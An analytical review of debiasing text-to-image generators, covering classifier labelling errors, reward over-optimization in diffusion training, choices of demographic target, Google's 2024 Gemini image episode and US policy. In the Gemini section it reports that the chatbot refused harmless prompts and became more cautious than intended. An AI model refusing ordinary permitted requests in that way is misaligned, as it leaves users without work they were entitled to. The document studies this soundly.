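How reliably classifiers label faces can vary greatly with the prompt. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three classifiers, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, on 1,832 faces from two generators that had been prompted for groups in which everyone had the same stated demographic. Cohen's kappa for each pair of classifiers was between 0.85 and 1.00. Onoda and colleagues, whose prompts named only an occupation, found kappas of 0.37 to 0.45 for race before training. The generators and categories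 also differed, but faces drawn to match a stated category are probably easier to classify. Error rates measured on them would then underestimate the errors on faces from neutral prompts.

One remedy is to have people label new faces at intervals during training and recalculate the matrix, but this requires many pictures when a group is rare. Estimating an accuracy of about 75% to within three percentage points takes around 800 faces from the group. If 3.4% of the pictures showed Black people, a developer would need about 24,000 pictures to find that many. Asking the generator for Black faces directly would require fewer pictures, but might again produce faces that are unusually easy to classify.

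A correction like CLEAM estimates only each group's total. It can show that the classifier counts too many faces as Latino, but not which faces it mislabelled, so the optimization may still reward or penalise the wrong pictures.

### Merged and missing categories

Some imbalances don't affect the Fairness Score even if every label is correct. Onoda and colleagues use a merged category for East and Southeast Asian faces, so the score is the same whether the two groups are equally common or every Asian face is East Asian. If each of the five categories makes up 20% of the pictures, the score is a perfect 1 in both cases. If East and Southeast Asian faces were counted separately, the all-East-Asian version would score 0.80.

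The reward may favour one of the merged groups. Four of the six descriptions that define CLIP's Asian category mention East Asia, and two mention Southeast Asia. Their average may lie closer to East Asian faces, which would then tend to score higher. Onoda and colleagues did not report the two groups separately, so their results can't show whether this happened.

Merging groups into one category also makes a correction for labelling errors less stable. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of East Asian faces and 60% of Southeast Asian faces as Asian. Its accuracy for the merged category is 75% if the two groups are equally common, but 90% if only East Asian faces remain. Training could therefore change the confusion matrix just by changing the mix of groups within the category.

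When a classifier lacks a category, it counts that category's faces under other groups. Suppose 10% of a generator's faces look Middle Eastern and the classifier, which has no such label, counts them all as White. If it measures a White share of 20%, half of those faces look Middle Eastern. Training could replace all of that half with White faces without changing the score. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* instead records an abstention when a classifier's output falls outside the categories in use, which at least shows how many faces those categories fail to cover.

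FairFace's count has a similar gap because it excludes pictures without a detected face, which fell from 4.4% to 1.4% of all pictures with MultiMaxPO. In the most extreme case, all the pictures excluded before training would show Black people and none of those excluded after training would. The Black share of all pictures would then have risen only from 7.7% to 8.3%, while the Black share of detected faces rose from 3.4% to 8.4%. That case is very unlikely, but having people label the excluded pictures would rule it out.

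## When the generator learns the classifier's cues

A developer can partly predict how a classifier's ordinary errors will shift the mix of people in the generated pictures. Training can also create new errors, because the generator may learn to raise its score without changing who appears.

Suppose the generator draws a man for the prompt "an engineer", and training rewards it for raising the classifier's "woman" score. The score can rise in three ways. The generator may draw an ordinary-looking woman instead, which is what the developer wants. It may draw an exaggerated version, such as a woman with very long hair and heavy makeup, because such faces score highest. Or it may keep drawing a man and add a cue that affects the classifier but doesn't make viewers see a woman, such as a slight change in skin texture. The reward can be the same in each case, so the developer needs other evidence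 to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Visible change | Exaggeration | Classifier-only cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training classifier | rises | rises | rises |
| Score from a different kind of classifier | rises | rises | rises little or not at all |
| Do people see the intended category? | yes | yes | no |
| Variety within the category | normal | low | tells little |

A classifier-only cue can work because a classifier adds up many small effects. A face crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each number changes by an amount too small to see, and each change raises the "woman" score relative to the "man" score by 0.00002. Together, the changes would raise it by 3, enough to move the probability of "woman" from 0.2 to more than 0.8. Learning a change that works across many pictures is harder than altering one photograph,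 but training gives a generator thousands of attempts.

### What happened when researchers trained the image network

Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared training different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training the U-Net, the network that draws the picture, sometimes gave faces an unnatural skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier confidently labelled as one gender while the lead author, who reviewed the pictures, saw the other.

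| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity to original picture (CLIP) | Similarity to original picture (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The similarity columns compare each picture with the one that the original generator made from the same prompt and noise. Training the U-Net reduced gender bias about as much as training the text encoder, but it changed the pictures far less. The U-Net may have learned to edit only the face, but the same pattern would also appear if the classifier changed its labels for some pictures while the people in them stayed the same. The lead author's review suggests that this happened in at least some pictures.

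Training both parts gives the best bias score, but mislabelled faces could explain its small advantage over training the text encoder alone. Its bias of 0.17 corresponds to a gender split of about 58.5 to 41.5, and the text encoder's 0.23 to about 61.5 to 38.5. The advantage would disappear if three in every 100 pictures made by training both parts were labelled as the rarer gender but looked like the more common one, assuming the text encoder produced no such pictures. The published examples show that these faces occur but not how often, and identifying them depends on one person's judgment.

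The U-Net version still scored slightly better than the text-encoder version on the separate evaluation classifier, so the problem became clear only when someone looked at the images.

The researchers recommend training the text encoder or the soft tokens, despite the higher bias score. This changes how the generator interprets the prompt but not how the U-Net draws faces. Training must therefore rely on how the generator already depicts women and men, which leaves less scope for "manipulating low-level pixels to signal gender and race". Classifier-only cues become less likely, but this does little about exaggeration, because the existing depictions may already be stereotyped.

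The recommended approach had a milder problem. When Shen and colleagues trained on occupations, sports, artistic prompts and personal descriptions together, the generator seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features. This may be because one loss rewards a confident label while another penalises any departure from the original picture. A man's face with a few features that the classifier associates with women could satisfy both.

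Some real people look androgynous, so androgynous faces in a generator's output are not necessarily a defect. But the classifier counts every face as a man or a woman, so a generator could reach a measured 50/50 split with many faces whose gender viewers would find hard to judge.

### The same problem with other rewards

Most research on reward over-optimization in image generators concerns rewards for quality, not demographic balance. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards while tracking other scores. Training on HPS, a model of human preference, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. A reward from an object detector, which checked whether the requested objects were present,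 led to simple scenes built around those objects, with lower scores for beauty and human preference.

Every reward also led to malformed pictures, with duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier, but the pictures were still over-saturated and malformed. By analogy, a cue that fools only one demographic classifier would probably be less useful if the generator were trained against two at once, but this wouldn't help with weaknesses the classifiers share.

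Hong and colleagues then tested whether common quality scores detect such damage. They assembled 202 pairs, each with one sound and one malformed picture for the same prompt. HPS rated the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. An aesthetic score rated the malformed picture higher in 118.

This weakens some of the evidence on picture quality in demographic training. Chen et al. and Onoda et al. both used an aesthetic score, among other measures, to show that training had not made the pictures worse. The 202 pairs mostly test the structure of objects, so they don't show that the faces in either study were damaged, but a stable aesthetic score can't rule out such damage.

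As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose an additional reward for pictures without visible defects. They used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model, which then chose the defect-free picture in 80% of the pairs. Adding this reward to HPS training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A developer could try something similar with faces on which people and the classifier disagree. The new detector would then be part of the reward, so the generator could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

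#### How small differences become strong signals

In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPS reward kept rising while picture quality collapsed around step 160. The paper attributes this to rescaling rewards within each group, which gives rewards of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 almost the same effect as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. When the pictures in a group are about equally good, training strongly reinforces whatever trivial detail separates them.

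A demographic reward could have the same weakness. MultiMaxPO, the method of Onoda and colleagues, rescales its credits separately for each category. If no face in a group looks Black, the "Black" scores might range only from 0.010 to 0.014, and darker lighting might account for the difference. Rescaling would turn that small difference into a full-strength training signal. Rescaling also lets the method reward a first small step toward a missing category, so whether it helps depends on what caused the difference in scores.

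*NormGuard* (2026) lists colour bias, unnatural lighting and over-sharpening among the typical results of over-optimizing preference scores. With a race classifier as the reward, a shift in colour or lighting could also change the apparent skin tone and therefore the classifier's label.

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning for all their training, and the generator exploited every reward they tried. They mention an earlier paper which proposed that reinforcement learning may still be less vulnerable to classifier-only cues, because it doesn't use the classifier's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel.

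### Which cues a classifier uses

A gender classifier could rely on face shape, but also on hair length, a beard or makeup. A race classifier could rely on skin tone, hair texture or lighting. A classifier's accuracy on photographs doesn't show which of these cues it uses, because many of them occur together.

One way to find out which cues a classifier uses is to make counterfactual faces, which are pairs of pictures that differ in only one feature. If adding lipstick to a face raises its "woman" score from 0.40 to 0.70, the classifier uses lipstick as a cue. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, automates this search. It keeps the finished classifier fixed and uses it to guide the training of a picture generator. It then finds controls in the generator that each change one feature, and selects those that most affect the classifier's output.

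Running such a test before training would help a developer anticipate which cues the generator might exaggerate. If adding lipstick alone changes the gender label on many images, training the generator to produce more images labelled as women may lead it to add more lipstick. The test has to use the same classifier as the reward, since another classifier may rely on different features. It may still miss cues that only the classifier detects, because it covers only changes that people can recognise and name.

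Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the cues their classifier, SpaFreq, uses. SpaFreq examines a filtered greyscale version of each picture as well as the original. Without the greyscale version, it labelled gender correctly in 91.2% of their 518 test pictures and race in 85.6%. With it, accuracy rose to 96.8% for gender and 91.9% for race. The greyscale version added no colour information, so emphasising shape, edges and texture seems to have helped. These results don't show whether the useful details came from facial features, hair, makeup or skin.

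Sensitivity to fine texture could make a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures and easier to exploit during training. Shen and colleagues saw damage to skin texture after training the U-Net. No one has shown that Fair-GRPO, the training method that uses SpaFreq, exploits texture this way, but a check for over-optimization should cover texture.

CLIP, the classifier Onoda and colleagues used as their reward, may use other cues. It scores the whole picture, and its category descriptions mention skin tone, so a generator might raise the "Black" score by darkening the skin, or perhaps the whole scene, without changing facial features or hair. The researchers did not test CLIP with counterfactual faces, so the importance of each cue is unknown.

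### How far the newer checks go

Chen and colleagues say Fair-GRPO avoided reward hacking, also called reward over-optimization. They plotted the training reward alongside their bias index, measured at several points during training. Both rose steadily, and the index reached about 0.67.

The index used prompts outside the training set, so the result shows that the improvement carried over to new wording. But SpaFreq provided both the reward and the index's labels. If the generator had learned a texture that made SpaFreq label men as women, both lines could have risen the same way.

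SpaFreq was highly accurate on the 518 hand-labelled pictures, but those came from eight generators that had not gone through Fair-GRPO training, so they can't show whether it stayed accurate as the faces changed. The original FairFace classifier was almost as accurate on race in the same test, so relabelling the trained generator's pictures with it would be a useful first check. The check would not be fully independent, because SpaFreq also learned from FairFace photographs.

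Some indirect evidence supports the method. When Onoda and colleagues trained with an adapted version of the method's count-based reward, using CLIP's labels, the scores from FairFace and the vision-language model also rose. A reward based on label counts can therefore produce changes that other classifiers detect, at least when the labels come from CLIP.

Both groups trained the image network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, contrary to the advice to leave that network alone. Because this network is a transformer instead of a U-Net, and the training method also differs, what Shen and colleagues found may not apply here, but it is a reason to look closely at the faces.

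#### Three evaluators for MultiMaxPO

The evidence for MultiMaxPO is stronger because two of its three evaluators were not used in the reward. The Fairness Score for race rose by 0.24 when measured with CLIP, 0.28 with FairFace and 0.36 with the vision-language model. If the generator had mainly learned cues that only CLIP detects, the score measured with CLIP should have risen the most, but it rose the least.

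A comparison of set sizes, meaning how many pictures the method considers together, is less reassuring.

| Set size | CLIP (training reward) | FairFace | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.773 | 0.642 |
| 7 | 0.683 | 0.759 | 0.635 |
| 13 | 0.703 | 0.759 | 0.629 |

All three scores improved as the set size increased to five. From five to 13, CLIP's score rose by 0.039 while the other two fell by 0.014 and 0.013. Each row comes from a single training run, and in the main experiment, the scores of repeated runs at size five had a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the two declines could be due to chance. CLIP's rise is less likely to be due to chance, but the other evaluators' scores did not show the same improvement.

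This is what one would expect at the start of over-optimization. Onoda and colleagues used a set size of five in their main experiments instead of 13, which had the highest CLIP score. A developer with only CLIP's results would have chosen the larger size.

On pictures that all three evaluators labelled alike, the Fairness Score for race rose from 0.284 to 0.695, and the score for combinations of race and gender rose from 0.376 to 0.771. The evaluators also agreed more often after training. Both findings make it unlikely that classifier-only cues explain most of the improvement.

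Agreement between classifiers is much less useful for detecting exaggeration, because every classifier can easily label a stereotypical face. If training made the faces in each category more stereotypical, agreement would probably rise. Restricting the analysis to faces on which the classifiers agree also removes most of those that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, the categories most in doubt.

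The paper shows complete batches for six occupations, so readers can inspect some of the results. For "ecologist", FairFace labelled 13 of the original 16 faces White. Of the 16 generated after training, it labelled four White, four Asian, three Black, three Latino and two Indian. Readers can't tell from six batches how often viewers would agree with such labels, and the researchers did not test this with human raters.

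### When everyone in a group looks alike

A generator can show every group equally often and still draw the people in each group almost identically. AlDahoul and colleagues call this racial homogenization. They found that Stable Diffusion XL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men as bearded, brown-skinned and wearing traditional clothing. A Fairness Score would not reflect this, because it depends only on how many faces fall into each category.

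The researchers treated balance and variety as separate problems and made a version of the generator for each. SDXL-Inc lets users set the share of each race and gender, and SDXL-Div makes faces within a race more varied.

The measured homogenization did not come from training against a classifier, but such training could make it more visible. If a generator draws Middle Eastern men in only one way, raising their share of its images from 2% to 15% would mostly produce more copies of the same stereotype.

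#### Whether the reward favours typical faces

Rewarding the highest-scoring picture might also narrow the range of faces within a group. Suppose MultiMaxPO compares 16 pictures. One scores 0.95 for "Latino", another scores 0.60 and the other 14 score 0.05 each. Many viewers might see the people in the first two pictures as Latino. With a set size of five, the method's formula gives those pictures credits of about 0.72 and 0.34 before rescaling, so training reinforces the first about twice as strongly as the second.

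The gap widens as the sets grow, because the weaker example more often competes with the stronger one. At a set size of 13, the credits are about 0.42 and 0.05. This could help explain why CLIP's score kept rising in the larger sets while the other evaluators' scores did not, although Onoda and colleagues did not test this.

The reward would favour typical-looking people only if typical faces get higher scores. That is plausible with CLIP, because a light-skinned Black person, for example, may match the "Black" descriptions less closely. Khan and Fu found that classifiers agreed most readily on White people who were blond, which also supports this. Shen and colleagues warn that defining groups with face classifiers may marginalise people with atypical facial features.

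Their own loss creates a similar pressure. A face with a probability of 0.60 for its target category contributes 0.51 to the loss, while one with 0.95 contributes 0.05. Training therefore keeps pushing the first face's probability up, even if viewers already place the face in the intended category. A reward that counts labels, such as the one Chen and colleagues use, creates less of this pressure because it treats all faces with the same label alike.

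All of this is an inference from how the rewards work. None of these three groups measured whether training made the people within a racial category look more alike.

### How to test for learned cues

A developer can start with an evaluator that differs from the training classifier in architecture and training data. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared two reward models with different architectures that had learned from the same human preferences, and found that they pushed the generator toward different biases. A second classifier with a different architecture is therefore less likely to reward the same trick, and different training labels further reduce the risk of shared mistakes.

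Human raters are still necessary because the developer wants to change how people perceive the pictures. The raters should see pictures from the original and trained generators in random order, without knowing which generator made each picture or how the classifier labelled it. They should be allowed to answer that they can't tell. They should also have varied backgrounds, because an observer's background can affect how they perceive race.

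The developer should compare how often raters disagree with the classifier before and after training. This should be done separately for each label, since a change in the mix of labels can change the average error rate by itself. Suppose raters see a man in 3% of the original generator's pictures that the classifier labels "woman". If the rate is still 3% after training, this is probably ordinary labelling error. If it rises to 12%, the generator has probably learned something that misleads the classifier. About 1,000 pictures per label would be enough to estimate a 3% rate to within roughly one percentage point.

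To detect exaggeration, the developer also has to measure variety within each group. One simple measure is the average similarity between all pairs of faces in category d:

S_d = (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

Here n is the number of faces in the category, and e_i is a list of numbers that describes face i. These lists should come from a model that played no part in training. If S_d rises after training, the faces have become more alike. Comparing S_d before training with its value for real photographs of the same group would show whether the generated faces were already too similar. The faces should be cropped first, because a plainer background could otherwise make the pictures seem more alike.

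This check could use existing pictures. The shares that Onoda and colleagues report imply about 100 faces labelled Black from the original generator and about 265 from the trained one. Less variety in the trained generator's set would be the first direct evidence that the method favours typical faces. Raters could then judge whether the faces had also become more stereotypical, which a similarity score can't determine.

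The developer should run these checks during training as well as at the end. If the reward keeps rising while the independent scores level off or fall over several checks, the developer should stop training. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is not a safe substitute, since picture quality collapsed after about 160 steps in *Pref-GRPO*, while the scores in the HPS experiment by Hong and colleagues held up for about 1,200. An evaluator that helps decide when to stop is no longer fully independent, so the developer should keep another for the final evaluation.

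*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping training early limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. If the classifier still gives high scores to a misleading texture or a stereotyped face, further training can bring the problem back.

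## Choosing the demographic mix to aim for

Even with a perfect classifier, a developer would still have to decide which mix to train for. Most of the experiments so far aimed for equal shares. A developer could instead match the national population, match the people who do the job, let users choose, or set no target at all.

### One occupation, five targets

The number of women in 100 pictures generated from the prompt "a scientist" can be compared with women's share of jobs in the United States. Gupta and Brown put that share at 48% for scientific jobs. Across all jobs it is 47.1%, the official figure that Abdel Magid and colleagues use as a baseline.

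| Target | Women among 100 generated scientists |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 |
| National figures | about 50 (population) or 47 (workforce) |
| Occupation statistics | 48 |
| User's choice | any number, such as 75 for a recruitment campaign aimed at women |
| No explicit target | 1 to 18, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion |

Here equal shares, national figures and occupation statistics all give nearly the same target, so a developer could start correcting the generator before deciding which is right. But in an occupation where 90% of workers are women, aiming for equal shares would mean showing five times as many men as matching the occupation statistics.

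For race, the targets are usually far apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* covers 161.3 million American workers in 2025, of whom 75.5% are White, 12.9% Black, 7.6% Asian and 19.9% Hispanic or Latino. These shares add up to 116%, even though the table omits smaller groups, because the Bureau also counts Hispanic people within the racial groups.

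A classifier gives each face only one label, so a developer first has to separate the overlapping groups. Without a Latino category, the White target is 75.5%. Counting every Hispanic worker as Latino could lower it to 55.6%, if all of them had also been counted as White, so the choice of categories alone could change the target by about 20 percentage points. The figures are also based on how people identify themselves, while the classifier labels faces by how they look.

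### The case for and against each target

Equal shares need no statistics and work the same way in every country. They make small groups visible and don't reproduce past exclusion from a profession in new pictures. In a survey experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, inclusive sets of faces lowered viewers' measured bias. This supports showing a wider range of people, but it doesn't show that equal shares are the best mix.

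The weakness of equal shares is that they depend on the list of categories. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces in one of four groups, so their target for all three together is 25% of the pictures. Onoda and colleagues treat White and Latino as two of five groups, so their target for those two alone is 40%. A generator that met one target would fail the other, even though both call for equal shares.

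National figures avoid that problem, because splitting a group doesn't change its total share. They also appeal to a school or public agency that wants its pictures to reflect its country. But a generator has users in many countries, and small groups would still rarely appear. If 7.6% of generated people were Asian, about 73% of four-picture sets would contain no Asian person.

The argument for matching occupation statistics is accuracy. A user who wants to illustrate an article about today's engineers may reasonably expect the pictures to resemble them. The usual objection is that such pictures repeat the disparities that discourage people from entering a profession. The statistics also differ between countries. Klassert and colleagues compared generators with the German workforce and reached a different conclusion from Gupta and Brown, who used American figures. Some prompts, such as "a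 happy person", don't name an occupation, so no occupation statistics apply to them.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) lets the user choose a uniform mix, one based on statistics, or a custom one. A language model looks up the statistics and gives its sources and a confidence level. If it finds nothing reliable, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin tones. The system then requests each group by name in the prompt and needs no training.

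In their example for "doctor", the language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. These are not official statistics, and a user would have to check the sources before relying on them. The choice of target greatly affects how far a model's images appear to be from it. AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labelled about 62% of Stable Diffusion XL's doctors White, which is 7 points above the language model's figure but 37 points above the 25% in an equal split between four groups.

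Nizam and Davis want the choice of target to be visible, so that others can dispute it and check whether the pictures match it. They don't claim to prevent biased targets. They can report an exact error only for targets defined by skin tone, because they build statistics-based prompts from racial categories but measure skin tone in the pictures.

*FairGen* (2025) likewise accepts any target and treats the definition of a fair mix as outside its scope. That is reasonable for a research paper, but someone still has to choose the default for users who never open the settings. User choice is also hard to combine with fine-tuning, because training builds one mix into the generator's weights, and a user who wants another mix needs a differently trained version.

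### Why having no target still changes the mix

Leaving out a demographic target may not be neutral, because developers also train generators to make pictures that people like. They use reward models that score quality, beauty or fit with the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether six of these models (PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore, CLIP and an aesthetic score) also favour certain people.

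In the first half of the study, they kept three fast generators fixed (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) and changed only the starting noise. Each of 100 rounds applied the update

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, c), c)]

Here ε is the starting noise, c is the prompt, G(ε, c) is the resulting picture and R is its reward. K discourages unusual noise, λ sets the weight of the reward, η is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise. The picture gradually changes in whatever direction raises its reward.

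The researchers wanted to start from a varied set of people, which the generators rarely produce on their own. They combined four races, two genders and 15 occupations, and made three reference pictures for each combination with another generator, FLUX.1-dev. They then searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. The prompt included the gender in the first stage of the search and left it out in the second. The search sometimes failed, so the groups ended up with different numbers of pictures.

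To label the generated pictures, they averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of real portraits for each demographic group in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. Each picture received the label of the group with the closest average.

| Reward being raised | Non-White pictures relabelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
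| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. More than 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP. None of the prompts asked for a change in race or gender.

When the researchers lowered the rewards instead of raising them, non-White pictures mostly kept their labels, and HPS and ImageReward turned some other pictures into ones labelled Black. This is evidence against the idea that pictures became white only because the search had found unusual noise, and any disturbance would return the generator to the white subjects it usually produces.

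A separate test used full-body prompts that did state the person's gender and sometimes race, such as a woman riding a bike. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a detector flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. A developer who checked only the number of women would miss this change.

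#### What the reward models prefer

In the second half of the study, the researchers looked for the cause by scoring existing pictures. They used three collections of matched images that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender, and paired them with prompts about occupations, character and beliefs. If the rewards measured only quality, the people's demographics shouldn't predict the scores.

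HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. The matched pictures sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or background, which could explain part of any single gap, but a similar pattern across several collections is harder to explain that way.

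For each occupation, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the American labour market. However, they also scored men higher in a substantial number of female-majority occupations, while they did not score women higher in male-majority ones. A developer who trains only for quality may therefore be training toward a distorted version of the occupation statistics without having chosen to.

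Abdel Magid and colleagues did not fine-tune a generator, so their percentages don't predict how far a trained model would shift. Fine-tuning changes the weights for all prompts and usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. CLIP was also both one of the rewards and the basis for the race labels, which makes the CLIP results harder to interpret. Still, the study gives developers a strong reason to count who appears in a model's images before and after any quality training. It also suggests that HPS may counteract a demographic reward when a developer combines the two.

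### How a target enters the training

Shen and colleagues can aim for unequal shares without changing their loss. For gender, their program tosses a fair coin for each picture in a batch. For a mix of 75% young and 25% old faces, it draws "old" with a probability of one in four. In a batch of four, the oldest-looking face should then be old whenever at least one draw is "old", which happens 68% of the time. The second-oldest should be old only 26% of the time, so its target is "young".

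The researchers applied this age target to every occupation while also balancing gender and race. A generator could have met all three targets by making the young people white women and the old people Black men. They prevented this by aligning age separately within each combination of gender and race.

| Generator | Old faces, average | Standard deviation across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 26.3 points |
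| Trained on gender and race | 14.7% | 21.6 points |
| Trained on gender, race and age | 24.8% | 9.1 points |

The average was almost exactly on target, and the gender and race results were as good as without the age target. The fall in the standard deviation matters more, because occupations varied widely around the original average of 20.2%. For example, the original generator drew all senators as old.

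Chen and colleagues give an extended reward for Fair-GRPO:

r(k) = ln(N · p_k / N_k)

p_k is the desired share of category k, and N and N_k are again the group's size and the category's count. For scientists, the occupation target of 48% women means 9.6 women in a group of 20. If the group contains three women and 17 men, each picture of a woman gets a reward of ln(9.6/3), or about 1.16, and each picture of a man gets ln(10.4/17), or about −0.49. The reward is zero when the count matches the target.

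Chen and colleagues tested only equal shares, and small targets could cause problems. If the target for a category is 5%, a group of 20 pictures should contain one from that category on average. Even a generator that had reached the target would produce none in 36% of groups, leaving no picture from that category to reward. Larger groups would help but require more computation.

With MultiMaxPO, a developer has to set category weights, and their effect depends on the set size. Onoda and colleagues tested this in a toy experiment with nine clusters of points, giving one rare cluster a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 1. By their formula, the best possible share for the favoured cluster is about 66% with sets of three, 53% with sets of four, 32% with sets of eight and 16% with sets of 32. The learned shares followed the same pattern, falling toward one in nine as the sets grew. The other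 two methods are therefore more convenient for an exact target such as 48% women.

### Why one target can't suit every prompt

The 25% age target shows why choosing a mix is difficult. It is plausible for many occupations, but it also applied to senators. This meant that three-quarters of senators should look younger than about 40, though few real senators are that young.

A prompt such as "a doctor" leaves the person's appearance open, so a developer can defend several demographic mixes. Prompts such as "a Viking warrior", "a German soldier in 1943" or "a village wedding in rural Japan" carry information about who was there, which equal shares of each group would contradict. Equal shares would also contradict a prompt that names a person or states someone's race, since only one answer fits.

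Onoda and colleagues accept this limit. They think a uniform target suits prompts that don't specify appearance, such as occupations, but not those "whose context implies a particular group". Their formula allows different weights for different prompts, and Fair-GRPO already counts each prompt's pictures separately. A developer could therefore set equal shares for "a doctor" and leave "a Viking warrior" out of the demographic reward.

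Training can change the pictures for a prompt even when the reward leaves that prompt out, because all prompts share the same weights. Shen and colleagues found that training on plainly worded occupation prompts also changed the pictures for occupation prompts with other styles and settings. This effect is desirable for a prompt like "a philosopher reading" but not for one about a medieval king. A developer could try to keep the pictures for historical prompts stable by including some of those prompts in training, with a content loss or a penalty for changing the pictures, and testing others afterwards.

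The boundary is not always clear. "A scientist in the 1950s" implies mostly, but not only, men in many countries. Someone has to decide whether the word "doctor" in a film script set in Lagos calls for Nigerian doctors or for a range. If a prompt is deliberately fictional, such as a request for Black Vikings in a fantasy novel, the user's wording should determine the mix.

### The Gemini episode

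In February 2024, Google ran into this problem with its public chatbot, Gemini, to which it had added image generation, including pictures of people, about three weeks earlier. Users received what Gizmodo (2024) described as historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that Gemini refused to draw white people.

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of products including Google Search and advertising, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

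Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan on two causes. Google's efforts to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The first problem explains the soldiers and Vikings, and the second at least some of the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

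Google withdrew the feature for internal testing, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff, Michigan Public (2024) reported. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. In August 2024, Google began letting paying users generate pictures of people again, using a newer generator, Imagen 3.

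We don't know whether a classifier's scores played any part. Google attributed the problem to its tuning, and Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes Raghavan as saying that the feature was built on a model called Imagen 2. Neither statement shows whether Google trained the generator against a classifier, fine-tuned it in another way or added instructions to users' prompts. Any of these could have produced the same pictures if Google had applied one goal to every prompt. The episode is therefore good evidence that an indiscriminate target is dangerous, but it isn't evidence about classifier rewards in particular.

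A later result suggests that the opposite failure is just as easy to produce. In Balestri's 2026 audit, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image returned White faces about 96% of the time for prompts such as "a person", where showing a range of people is easiest to justify.

### The political dispute

Critics of Google saw the Gemini pictures as proof that developers were putting ideology above accuracy. The argument reached American government policy on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order opposes manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output, and its examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

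The order directed federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and prioritizes historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not cover what companies offer to the public.

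The order's definition of a language model refers to answers in natural language, so a stand-alone image generator seems to fall outside it, although the order's best-known example concerns pictures. A chatbot that also generates images is a less certain case. If the principles did apply, a mix that the user selects would be the easiest to defend, while a hidden target of equal shares would be the hardest. Occupation statistics might count as accurate, but a developer would still have chosen them over other figures.

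In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Much of the memorandum concerns documentation, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, but none of it prescribes a demographic mix.

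Supporters of the order argued that taxpayers shouldn't fund systems with a concealed agenda. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, considered it a light touch because developers could comply by disclosing how they steer their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government was using its buying power to push companies away from reducing bias, and that this could make their models less accurate. Civil rights advocates rejected the label "woke AI" and said the real problem was technology that discriminates.

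Both sides appeal to accuracy, but they measure it against different things. Most people draw the same conclusion from the historical record about what a Viking looked like. A generator that shows 1% to 18% women for "a scientist" is inaccurate by the government's own workforce figures, and a developer can correct it only by intervening in who appears.

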